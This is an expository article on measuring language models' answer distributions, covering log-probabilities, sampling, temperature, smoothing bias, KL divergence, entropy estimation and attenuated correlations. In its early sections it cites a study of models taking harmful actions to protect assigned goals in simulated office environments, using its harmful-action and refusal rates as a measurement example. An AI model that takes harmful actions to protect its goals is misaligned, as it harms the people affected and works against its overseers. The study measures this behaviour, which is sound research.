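# Measuring a language model's answer distribution: sampled answers, log-probabilities and smoothing bias

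## Two ways to measure how often a model gives each answer

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. If the text ends in a question, these probabilities determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer. The answer probabilities for a fixed prompt and a fixed way of generating text are the model's *answer distribution*.

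A researcher can compute how often a model gives each answer from the probabilities the model outputs, or have the model answer many times and count. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, use both methods and call them the logit view and the sampling view. The two should agree if they use the same settings, enough samples and the same rule for what counts as an answer. In practice, a study may take ten or a hundred samples and add something to the counts to remove zeros, and then the choice of method matters.

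Take a question of the kind that social surveys ask:

> How important is family in your life? (A) Very important. (B) Rather important. (C) Not very important. (D) Not at all important. Answer with one letter.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

The network's final output is a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens, so p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). Suppose A, B, C and D are the whole vocabulary, with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. (The numbers come from an example by Jurafsky and Martin, who attach them to four words.) The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and their sum is about 7.5, so the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The *log-probability* of A is the natural logarithm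 of its probability, about −0.81.

A real vocabulary is far larger, so the four letters never hold quite all the probability. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) handles this in the usual way. It instructs the model to output only a letter, takes the logits of A to D at the end of the prompt, and applies softmax to those four alone. This method, called a *first-token readout*, needs one pass through the model, but it discards how much of the total probability the letters held. If they held only 0.30, and the rest sat on tokens that open a refusal, the rescaled probabilities would look the same as if the letters had held all of it.

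One answer can also have several spellings. *RBCorr* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space, since the model's vocabulary treats them as different tokens. A company's programming interface (API) may also return only part of the list of probabilities. For *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the API returned the 20 most likely first tokens. An option letter missing from those 20 has no measured probability, so the study shares the leftover probability equally among the missing letters, up to a cap, and rescales. Log-probability measurements can therefore include filled-in values too, for the unlikely answers.

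For an answer of several tokens the chain rule applies: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Jurafsky and Martin ask who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Say the model gives "Charles" 0.80 and then, with "Charles" in place, gives "Darwin" 0.95. The answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, −0.223 − 0.051 = −0.274, which is why software works with log-probabilities. (Strictly, the probability that the model replies with these two tokens and nothing more needs one further factor, for the token that ends the response.)

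The first token alone would have given 0.80. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that a first-token probability is only an upper bound on the probability of the full answer, because other answers may begin with the same token, as "Charles Dickens" does. First-token readouts can also differ from the text a model writes, as discussed later.

Some work deliberately departs from the chain rule. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, scores each option by the geometric mean of its token probabilities so that long options aren't penalized for their length. For "Charles Darwin", this score is √0.76, or about 0.87, which is higher than the probability of "Charles" alone. The probability of the whole answer can't be higher than that of "Charles", so these scores can rank options but don't form an answer distribution.

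### Drawing responses and counting them

The second method needs no access to the model's internals. We draw n responses to the same prompt, map each one to an answer, and count how often each answer appears. If c of the n responses give answer A, the *sampled frequency* of A is c/n.

Mapping responses to answers is trivial when the responses are single letters, but free text requires judgement, including about which responses to count in the denominator. Jaipersaud and Creager study conflicts in which a model can protect a goal only by doing something harmful. A second language model labels each response as the harmful action, a refusal, or neither. If 100 responses include 5 harmful actions, 15 refusals and 80 that do neither, the harmful-action rate is 5% of all responses but 25% of those that settle the conflict. In their simulated office environments, low harmful-action rates came mostly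 from runs that never reached a decision, so the two rates would support quite different conclusions about the model.

The advantage of the raw frequency is that it is *unbiased*. Its average over many repetitions of the experiment is p, the true probability of A, however small the number of responses n. If each response scores 1 for giving A and 0 otherwise, each score has mean p and variance p(1−p). The raw frequency is the average of n independent scores, so it has mean p and variance p(1−p)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its error in one repetition, is therefore √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.44, this is about 0.05 with 100 responses and 0.16 with ten. Halving the standard error takes four times as many responses.

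For rare answers, an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true probability. If an answer has probability p = 0.001 and we draw n = 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.003, three times the probability itself. In about nine experiments out of ten, the answer will not appear at all (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). In most of the others it will appear once, giving an estimate of 0.01, which is ten times too high.

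Open-ended questions can call for both methods, with sampling used to find the answers and log-probabilities used to weight them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) includes questions with answers such as "umbrella", "sun hat" and "sunglasses". When the chain rule was applied to a fixed list of correct answers, the probabilities for an untrained baseline were all close to zero. The study's other method generates 100 words from the model, groups those with the same meaning, computes each word's probability by the chain rule, and rescales the groups' probabilities to sum to one.

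### Temperature and top-p change what is being measured

"Unbiased" needs an object. The raw frequency is unbiased for the distribution that the responses came from, and two common settings alter that distribution.

*Temperature*, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 favour the leading token and values above 1 even things out. *Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose total reaches p, and discards the rest. (This p is a setting, unrelated to the probability p above.) For the family question, with the logits given earlier:

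| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| τ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| τ = 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| τ = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

The temperature rows follow Jurafsky and Martin. In the last row, A, B and C together reach 0.92, so D is excluded and will never appear, however many responses are sampled. Ten thousand responses at τ = 0.5 will give a precise estimate of 0.59 for A, which is the wrong value if the intended quantity is 0.44. Both settings are applied at each token, so the total for a multi-token answer generally can't be corrected afterwards without the token-level probabilities.

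Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, compared sampling with log-probabilities, partly because earlier studies had not reported their temperatures. They had gpt-3.5-turbo judge whether texts were hateful, abusive or offensive, using 101 texts from each of three datasets. They drew ten responses per text at temperatures of 2.0, 0.8 and nearly 0, with top-p set to 1, and compared the estimates from both methods with human annotators' votes. The best sampled estimates were slightly closer to the human votes than the log-probability estimates were. This is weak evidence for sampling because the margins were small and, with only ten responses, a measured frequency can change only in steps of about 0.1.

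On the dataset of Brexit-related hate speech, lowering the temperature reduced the sampled estimates' cross-entropy (a penalty for putting little probability where the humans put a lot) from 0.52 to 0.34 and then 0.25. The log-probability estimates barely changed, with cross-entropies of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.40. This pattern would fit an API that reports log-probabilities before applying the temperature. If so, the two methods were measuring the same distribution only near a temperature of 1.

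### Four measures

The *entropy* of a distribution, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one answer is certain and, for two answers, at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so, as Pavlovic and Poesio warn, two distributions can have equal entropy and still disagree. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.33.

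*Total variation* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. It equals the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any set of answers.

*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is KL(P, Q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It weights the logarithm of each ratio by the first distribution's probabilities, so the order of the distributions matters. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.99, 0.01), KL(P, Q) is 0.14 and KL(Q, P) is 0.07.

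*Log-odds* put a probability on an unbounded scale, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. With only two answers, the log-odds of one answer equal its logit minus the other's, which Jaipersaud and Creager call the logit margin. They average it over ten wordings of each question, and note that averaging margins gives a different result from averaging probabilities. For instance, margins of 0 and 6 average to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, but the probabilities for the two margins average to 0.75.

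The measures part company near certainty:

| First distribution | Second distribution | Entropy, first and second | Total variation | KL (first, second) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.59, 0.41) | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.33, 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.40 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.06, 0 | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

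The total variation distance is the same in the first two rows, but the change in log-odds is more than six times as large in the second. In the last row, the total variation distance is close to zero, but the KL divergence is infinite.

### Why researchers smooth the counts

The case in that last row is common in sampling. If we ask the family question 100 times and the model answers A every time, the raw frequencies are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, stresses that a single zero estimate for an answer that can occur makes the KL divergence from the true distribution infinite. *Symbolic Density Estimation for Discrete Distributions* (2026) gives the undefined logarithm of zero as its reason for abandoning raw frequencies.

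The standard remedy is *add-α smoothing*, which adds a constant α to the count c of each of the K possible answers before dividing, so the estimate becomes (c + α)/(n + Kα). With α = 1, the hundred A's give estimates of 101/104 = 0.971 for A and 1/104 = 0.0096 for each of the others. *Marginal Log-Likelihood Increments under Dirichlet-Smoothed Markov Estimation* (2026) includes a smaller example with α = ½, where counts of 0 and 2 become probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6.

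Laplace proposed add-one smoothing for two outcomes, and Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* traces its use to statisticians writing between 1920 and 1948. A good argument for it is a guarantee, cited by Mourtada, that the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the add-one estimate is at most K/n for K possible answers and n responses, whatever the true distribution is. For four answers and 100 responses, that bound is 0.04. But KL divergence in this direction mainly penalizes estimates that are too low. Estimating a one-in-a-million answer at one in a hundred adds very little to the divergence, even though the estimate is 10,000 times too high, a serious error for anyone who cares about that answer.

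Chen and Goodman point out another weakness of add-one smoothing, which is that it gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither pair occurs in the data, though the first is surely more common. In the same way, C and D get 0.0096 each, even if the model is a thousand times more likely to give one than the other. Smoothing also pulls every estimate towards equal probabilities, by an amount calculated in the next section.

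### What an attribution claim compares

An *attribution claim* is a claim that a model's answers come from, or resemble, a particular source. The sources relevant here are prompts, populations, training data and other models.

Evidence that an answer is due to the prompt comes from comparing the answer distributions with and without some piece of the prompt's text. Jaipersaud and Creager kept the conflict between goal and harm fixed and placed it in a fictional scenario. This moved the probabilities towards refusal for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the only model they tested.

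Attribution to a population means comparing the model's answer distribution with the survey answers of a country or group. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes the model's likelihood for each survey option and rescales these likelihoods to sum to 100%. On the paper's question about the importance of family, the model PaLM-62b put most of the probability on "very important". To tell whether that resembles a given country, we need to know what share of its respondents chose each option.

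One kind of claim about training data is that a model gives an answer because of something it was trained on. A direct test is to compare the answer distributions of two models, one trained with the documents in question and one without. An easier test is to check whether, over many questions, answers that are more common in the training text also get more probability. Another kind of claim is that a text, or the unnamed model behind an API, derives from a known source model. The evidence for this is how closely two models' distributions match on the same prompts.

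All of these use either a distance between two answer distributions or a correlation, across many questions, between a number taken from the distribution and some property of the supposed source. An estimation error that is the same for every question shifts all the numbers equally, so it doesn't affect a correlation. But an error that depends on how *peaked* the distribution is, meaning how close it comes to putting all its probability on one answer, can change the correlation. Peaked distributions are common. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that probabilities read from language models are usually much sharper than the spread of opinion among people, with most of the probability on a few answers.

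## What smoothing does to a peaked answer distribution

Add-α smoothing can badly distort the estimated answer distribution when a single answer dominates, but it has no systematic effect when all answers are equally likely.

### The pull towards equal probabilities

Suppose a model gives some answer with probability p and we draw n responses. The answer's count c averages np over many repetitions, so the smoothed estimate (c + α)/(n + Kα) averages (np + α)/(n + Kα). Now define the *shrinkage weight* λ = Kα/(n + Kα). Then n/(n + Kα) equals 1 − λ, α/(n + Kα) equals λ/K, and

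average smoothed estimate = (1 − λ)p + λ/K.

Smoothing therefore mixes the raw frequency with 1/K, the probability each answer would have if all K were equally likely. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) describes its smoothing as shrinkage towards a uniform background. Smoothing is also equivalent to adding Kα imaginary responses, spread evenly over the answers, and λ is their share of the total. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) calls the number of imaginary responses the "a priori sample size".

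Subtracting p gives the bias, λ(1/K − p). It is zero when p = 1/K, positive for rarer answers and negative for more common ones. For a given λ, it is largest in magnitude when one answer is certain. Questions with the same n, K and α have the same λ, so any difference in their bias comes only from how peaked their answer distributions are.

More responses reduce λ and more possible answers increase it. With α = 1 and four possible answers, λ is 0.17 for 20 responses and 0.04 for 100. With the same α but ten possible answers, it is 0.33 for 20 responses.

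Smoothing introduces bias but reduces random error, multiplying the standard error by 1 − λ. An error bound in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) includes a sampling term, which is zero for an answer that is certain or impossible, and a bias term equal to λ|p − 1/K|. If all four answers have probability 0.25, add-one smoothing of 20 responses is a clear improvement because it cuts the standard error from 0.097 to 0.081 without introducing bias. But if an answer's true probability is 0.97, smoothing cuts the standard error only from 0.038 to 0.032 and introduces a bias of −0.12.

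### Twenty responses to a one-sided question

Take the question about the importance of family again, and suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.97 for "very important" and 0.01 for each of the other three answers. We draw 20 responses and add one to each count, so λ = 4/24, or one sixth. The average estimates are:

- top answer: (5/6 × 0.97) + (1/6 × 0.25) = 0.85
- each other answer: (5/6 × 0.01) + (1/6 × 0.25) = 0.05

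On average, smoothing makes the rare answers look five times as common as they are. Asking a thousand such questions, with 20 responses each, wouldn't remove this bias, because it is the same each time.

The effect on entropy is worse. The true entropy is 0.168 nats (a *nat* is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The most one-sided sample has 20 responses for one answer and none for the others. Smoothing turns those counts into 0.875 and three values of 0.042, which have an entropy of 0.51 nats. Every other sample gives a higher figure, and the average is about 0.58. The smoothed estimate is therefore at least three times the true entropy for every sample.

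Raw counts err in the other direction, underestimating entropy on average. The chance that all 20 responses are "very important" is 0.97^20, or about 54%, and in those samples the raw entropy is zero. Over all samples, it averages about 0.115 nats, roughly two thirds of the true value.

### A ceiling on the log scale

Many comparisons use the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. In the example, the true log ratio of the top answer to any other is ln(0.97/0.01) = 4.57. The smoothed estimate is largest when every response gives the top answer. The top answer's estimated probability is then (n + α)/(n + Kα), an unseen answer's is α/(n + Kα), and the log ratio is ln((n + α)/α). With 20 responses and α = 1, the largest possible estimate is therefore ln 21 = 3.04, which is below the true value.

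Now suppose a second model gives each of the other answers a probability of one in a million. Its true log ratio is 13.8, but almost every sample of 20 will be unanimous, so the estimate will again be 3.04. The second model gives the rare answers about 10,000 times less often than the first, yet more than half of the first model's samples produce the same estimate. The highest possible estimate grows only with the logarithm of n, so an estimate of 4.57 requires at least 96 responses, and 13.8 requires about a million.

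If an answer never appears in n responses, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. An answer with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of being missed all n times, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. With 100 responses the bound is 3%, and ruling out a probability above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 responses.

If an answer never appears in 20 responses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at 15% (the exact figure is 14%). Add-one smoothing gives the unseen answer 4%, but the sample is consistent with any probability from 0 to 14%, including one in a million. The 4% comes from the smoothing convention, and a researcher who reports it without the interval makes it look like a measurement. Because smoothing gives every category a positive probability, *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* treats a category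 as covered only when its probability is large relative to the smoothing floor or passes a stated threshold.

### Why a tiny constant doesn't solve the problem

Making the constant so small that λ is practically zero removes the bias in the probabilities. It doesn't help on the log scale, because the constant then determines the result for every unseen answer.

With α = 0.01, the ceiling in the example rises from 3.04 to 7.60, so a unanimous sample gives a log ratio far above the true 4.57. If one of the rare answers appears once, its estimated log ratio drops to 2.94. A single response out of 20 moves the estimate from much too high to much too low. With α = 1, the same response would move it only from 3.04 to 2.30. The larger constant therefore gives a more stable estimate, but one that is always too low.

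KL divergence has the same weakness. Suppose an answer has a share of 0.05 in one sample and is missing from the other, where the researcher replaces the zero with a small constant ε. The answer adds 0.05 × ln(0.05/ε) to the divergence from the first sample to the second:

| Value used for the missing answer | Contribution to KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1/24 (add-one, 20 responses) | 0.01 |
| 0.01 (the true probability in the example) | 0.08 |
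| 10⁻³ | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.66 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.77 |

Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds 0.115 nats to the divergence, even though the data haven't changed. A share of 0.05 may be a single response in a sample of 20, and an answer with a true probability of 0.01 will be missing from 82% of samples that size. So one chance response and the code's default ε may be enough to make the divergence 0.77 rather than 0.31.

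Published studies of language models use values from across this range. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the preferences a model states with those its choices reveal, adds 0.001 to the probabilities in the denominator. It also uses base-10 logarithms, so multiplying its divergences by 2.3 converts them to nats. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents with real ones and adds 10⁻⁹ to each *count*. With 20 responses, that gives a missing answer a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the contribution in the table would be 1.04 nats. The study then averages the divergence over questions, weighting them equally, so a few questions with a missing answer could account for much of the average.

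*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) does more to show that its choice of ε is harmless. It works with the model's own probabilities, so its zeros come from rounding, and it uses ε = 10⁻⁷ with checks at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Across those values, the contribution in the table would range from 0.54 to 0.77. The study provides better evidence by also reporting total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two and is always finite. When the researchers fine-tuned models on survey responses, the median of all three measures fell in all 12 combinations of model and survey, so the direction of that result can't be due to ε.

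Some studies avoid the difficulty by not using KL divergence. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on population statistics, uses the sum of absolute differences instead, because KL is sensitive to low-probability events. Raw frequencies are good enough for such measures. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) notes that they achieve the best possible worst-case rate for total variation, and also for KL divergence taken in reverse, from the estimate to the truth. In the reversed form, an answer missing from the sample contributes nothing. So if a researcher knows one of the two distributions exactly and it has no zeros, putting the sampled distribution first makes smoothing unnecessary, although the result measures something slightly different.

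In the usual direction, no choice of constant works in general. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) states that, without restrictions on the two distributions, no estimator of the divergence between them is guaranteed to approach the true value as the samples grow (that is, none is consistent). Intuitively, the second distribution may make an answer so rare that it never appears in the sample. The sample then looks the same whether the answer's probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰, but the divergence is very different.

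### Correcting the entropy

There are ways other than smoothing to deal with the bias in raw entropy. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reviews why the bias exists. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the estimated probabilities lower it on average (Jensen's inequality). With K possible outcomes and a large number of samples n, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. In the paper's examples, which use 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 equally likely outcomes, the estimated diversity keeps rising with the number of samples. At moderate sample sizes, it falls further below the true value when there are more outcomes. Open-ended questions, with thousands of possible answers, would have a similar bias.

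The *Miller–Madow correction* adds an estimate of this shortfall, (m − 1)/(2n), where m is the number of different answers in the sample. It uses m because the number of possible answers, K, may be unknown. In our example, it adds 0.025 nats to a sample with two different answers and nothing to a unanimous one. The 54% of samples that are unanimous therefore stay at zero, and the average rises only from 0.115 to about 0.128, a quarter of the way to the true value of 0.168. Using K instead of m would add 0.075 to every sample's estimate and bring the average to 0.19, which is closer to the true value. But it would also assign an entropy of 0.075 to a model that always gives the same answer.

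Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, applied the Miller–Madow correction to very small samples. Zhao stopped a model after each step of its reasoning on a maths problem, had it complete the answer five times, and computed the entropy of the answers to see whether it ever rose between steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 problems, 68.8% of the reasoning chains without a rise ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. With five completions the correction can be as large as 0.4 nats, but Zhao concludes that it would not change which chains are classified as having a rise.

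This check is weaker than it looks because the correction can't turn a rise in entropy into a fall, or the reverse, when all five completions yield an answer. Five answers can split in only seven ways (all the same, four and one, three and two, and so on), and a split with higher entropy never has fewer distinct answers. Changing the number of completions is a more informative test. The share of chains without a rise was 84% with three completions per step, 74% with five, and 70% with ten, though the test with ten used a smaller set of 212 problems. Small samples evidently miss some of the rises. The gap in accuracy stayed between 21 and 23 percentage points throughout, which supports Zhao's finding better than the entropy correction does.

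In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) had 104 people and three AI models solve 100 puzzles with three to eight correct solutions each, and drew 100 responses per puzzle from each model. They computed total variation and entropy from raw proportions. They smoothed the counts, by adding half a count to each solution, only when they correlated the logarithms of two distributions. They state that their entropy estimates are biased downward, but they do not correct them.

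Wang and colleagues used half-count smoothing elsewhere, but not for entropy. This mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was nearly deterministic on the Sudoku puzzles, with an average entropy of 0.02 on a scale where 1 means that all solutions are equally likely. With smoothing, even 100 identical responses would have scored 0.06 on a puzzle with three solutions and 0.10 on one with eight, so the average could not have been as low as 0.02.

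The sampling bias they accepted instead is small. With 100 responses and eight solutions, the formula above gives a bias of 0.035 nats, or less than 0.02 on their scale. Averaged over all puzzles, people scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.29, so it can't explain why the people's solutions were more varied.

### Choosing the constant

The standard constants differ enough to change the picture. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) lists the two most common, α = 1 (the Laplace estimator) and α = ½ (the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, also known as Jeffreys'). *Entropy and inference, revisited* treats these as members of one family, along with α = 1/K and, in the limit α → 0, the raw frequencies. For the four-answer example with 20 responses:

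| Constant | λ | Average estimate, top answer | Average estimate, each other answer | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 3.04 |
| α = ½ | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.71 |
| α = 1/K = ¼ | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 4.39 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.60 |
| Raw counts | 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |
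| True value | | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.168 | 4.57 |

Jeffreys' constant roughly halves the bias of add-one smoothing, but the lowest entropy estimate it allows is still nearly twice the true value. With a constant of about 0.2, a unanimous sample would give the right entropy for this question, but the same constant would give the wrong entropy for a question with true probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. To choose the right constant for each question, a researcher would already have to know the entropy that the sample is meant to estimate.

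*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* reports no general agreement about the best constant to add to each count, and warns that a bad choice can easily give worse estimates than the raw counts. *Entropy and inference, revisited* explains that each constant corresponds to a prior, an assumption about which distributions are likely before any data arrive. When there are many possible answers, the choice of constant almost determines the entropy, and the prior dominates the estimate until the data are plentiful.

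Smoothing can greatly change the estimated entropy for an open-ended question. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and a model gives the same one in all 100 samples. The estimated entropy is 6.58 nats with α = 1, which is 95% of the maximum, but only 0.12 nats with α = 1/K. The choice of α alone determines whether the model appears to answer almost at random or to give the same answer almost every time.

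Other methods add the constant to only some of the counts. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares word frequencies in benchmarks with those in a training corpus, and gives a count of one only to words missing from the corpus. This distorts less than add-one smoothing because nearly every word in the benchmarks occurs in the corpus. The same method wouldn't help with a small, peaked sample. Twenty identical responses to a four-answer question would become counts of 20, 1, 1 and 1, which puts the top answer at 0.870, slightly below the 0.875 from add-one smoothing.

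Smoothing can also shrink estimates towards something better than equal probabilities. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) filled in tables of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of lung cancer given smoking, from limited data. They asked a language model to estimate each probability, q, and distributed the imaginary responses according to q. The bias then becomes λ(q − p), which is small when q is close to p, even if p is sharply peaked. Across 80 networks of such tables, this method consistently beat adding equal counts, most clearly with 3 to 30 samples. With 10,000 samples, raw frequencies were best.

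This kind of smoothing can bias an attribution claim when the target q comes from the supposed source, such as the survey answers of a particular country. Smoothing moves the model's estimated distribution towards that country's answers by construction, so some of the resemblance the researcher then measures will come from the smoothing itself.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Statisticians still recommend add-constant smoothing because they usually judge an estimator by its worst case. *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (2015) sets out the standard formulation, in which the worst case is the largest expected KL divergence from the truth to the estimate over all possible true distributions. A *minimax* estimator makes this value as small as possible. For raw frequencies the value is infinite, because they assign zero probability to any answer that was not sampled.

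Add-one smoothing does well. Mourtada tightens the limit in the guarantee described earlier from K/n to ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)), which is 0.134 nats for four answers and 20 responses. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) cites the best achievable limit, which for large n is about (K − 1)/2n, half the add-one limit. The estimator that reaches it also adds a constant to each answer's count, but the constant depends on how often that answer has appeared. Mourtada also studies guarantees that must hold with high probability as well as on average. For these, add-one smoothing is optimal among methods that ignore the desired confidence level, but a method whose constant depends on that level can do better.

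These are good reasons to smooth when predicting the model's next response if confident mistakes are heavily penalized. In the family example, the expected divergence of the add-one estimate is about 0.08 nats, well within the limit, even though the estimate gives the rare answers five times their true probability. The guarantee limits one kind of error on each question, but that error can still vary between questions, which can weaken or even reverse a correlation, as the next section shows.

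*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) extends the add-one guarantee to any target distribution Q, such as a population's answers. The expected divergence from Q to the smoothed estimate exceeds the true divergence from Q to the model by at most ln((n + K)/(n + 1)), which is again 0.134 here. The bound does not limit how far the smoothed estimate can understate the true divergence.

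Suppose a population Q splits evenly over the four answers, and we draw 20 responses from each of three models. The first model also splits evenly, so its true divergence from the population is zero, but the smoothed estimate averages 0.06. The second model gives the answers probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its true divergence is 2.08, but the estimate averages 0.94. The third model gives each of the three rarer answers a probability of one in a million. Its true divergence is about 9, but the estimate is almost always 1.03. All three results satisfy the guarantee, yet by the estimate the second and third models look almost equally far from the population.

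## How an estimated correlation can disappear or change sign

Smoothing alone can't reverse a correlation if every question has the same number of responses n, number of possible answers K and constant α, and the analysis uses probabilities rather than their logarithms. Each smoothed estimate is then the raw frequency times 1 − λ, plus λ/K, where 1 − λ and λ/K are the same for every question. Multiplying a variable by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change its correlations, so the smoothed and raw frequencies have the same correlation with, say, how often each answer occurs in the training data. The slope of the relation shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size.

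Sampling noise in raw frequencies pulls the correlation towards zero but can't systematically reverse it. Raw frequencies are unbiased, so their random errors don't rise or fall with the other variable. In a small dataset, chance can still produce the wrong sign, but this becomes less likely as the number of questions grows.

A systematic reversal needs a nonlinear scale such as log-odds, smoothing that differs between questions, or an error that is related to both variables.

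### Noise hides correlations between small probabilities

Statisticians call the pull towards zero *attenuation*. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives its size for a regression slope. If the typical error in the explanatory variable is a third of that variable's true spread, the measured slope is about 90% of the true slope. If the error is as large as the spread, the measured slope is half the true slope. Errors in the outcome variable don't bias the slope, but errors in either variable weaken a correlation.

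For a correlation, the relevant quantity is the *reliability* of the measured frequencies, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between questions. The rest is sampling variance, which averages p(1 − p)/n. The expected correlation is roughly the true one times the square root of the reliability. Suppose the true correlation between an answer's probability and some property of the supposed source is 0.60:

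| Answer's probability across questions | Responses per question | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.20 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| mean 0.02, standard deviation 0.01 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| mean 0.02, standard deviation 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Twenty responses are enough in the first row. In the second row, the typical sampling error is three times as large as the real differences between questions, which removes most of the correlation. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a study could easily report no relation.

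A correlation can disappear when the sampled answers vary too little. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes repeatedly asking Llama-3.3-70B to name a single travel destination and getting the same one every time at a temperature of 0.2. If this happens on every question, the top answer's frequency is always 1, and its correlation with any other variable is undefined.

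The study's preferred method was to have the model write out a whole distribution in one response, which produced 34 or 35 destinations. But the distribution a model writes out can be far from its answer distribution. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678 when asked to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, although the model usually describes such distributions correctly.

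A standard correction for attenuation, which goes back to Spearman in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula and warns that underestimating the reliabilities makes the corrected correlation too high. The paper clips any result beyond ±1 to that limit.

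To estimate the reliability, a researcher can split the responses in half and correlate the two sets of frequencies across questions. In the table's second row, two halves of ten responses would have an expected correlation of only about 0.05, and the observed correlation would often be negative by chance. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), which develops a split-half correction for regression slopes, flags or discards splits whose correlation is zero or negative. With sampled frequencies, a researcher can also estimate the noise variance more directly, by applying the binomial formula to the counts.

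*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applied a similar idea to scores that two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations. It estimated an attenuation factor of 0.88 from the disagreement between the models. It then used each model's scores to correct for noise in the other's, which raised the coefficient in a wage regression from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper describes this increase as exactly what the factor predicts, but dividing 0.080 by 0.88 gives only 0.091, an increase of 14% rather than 25%. The method also assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful because both models come from the same company.

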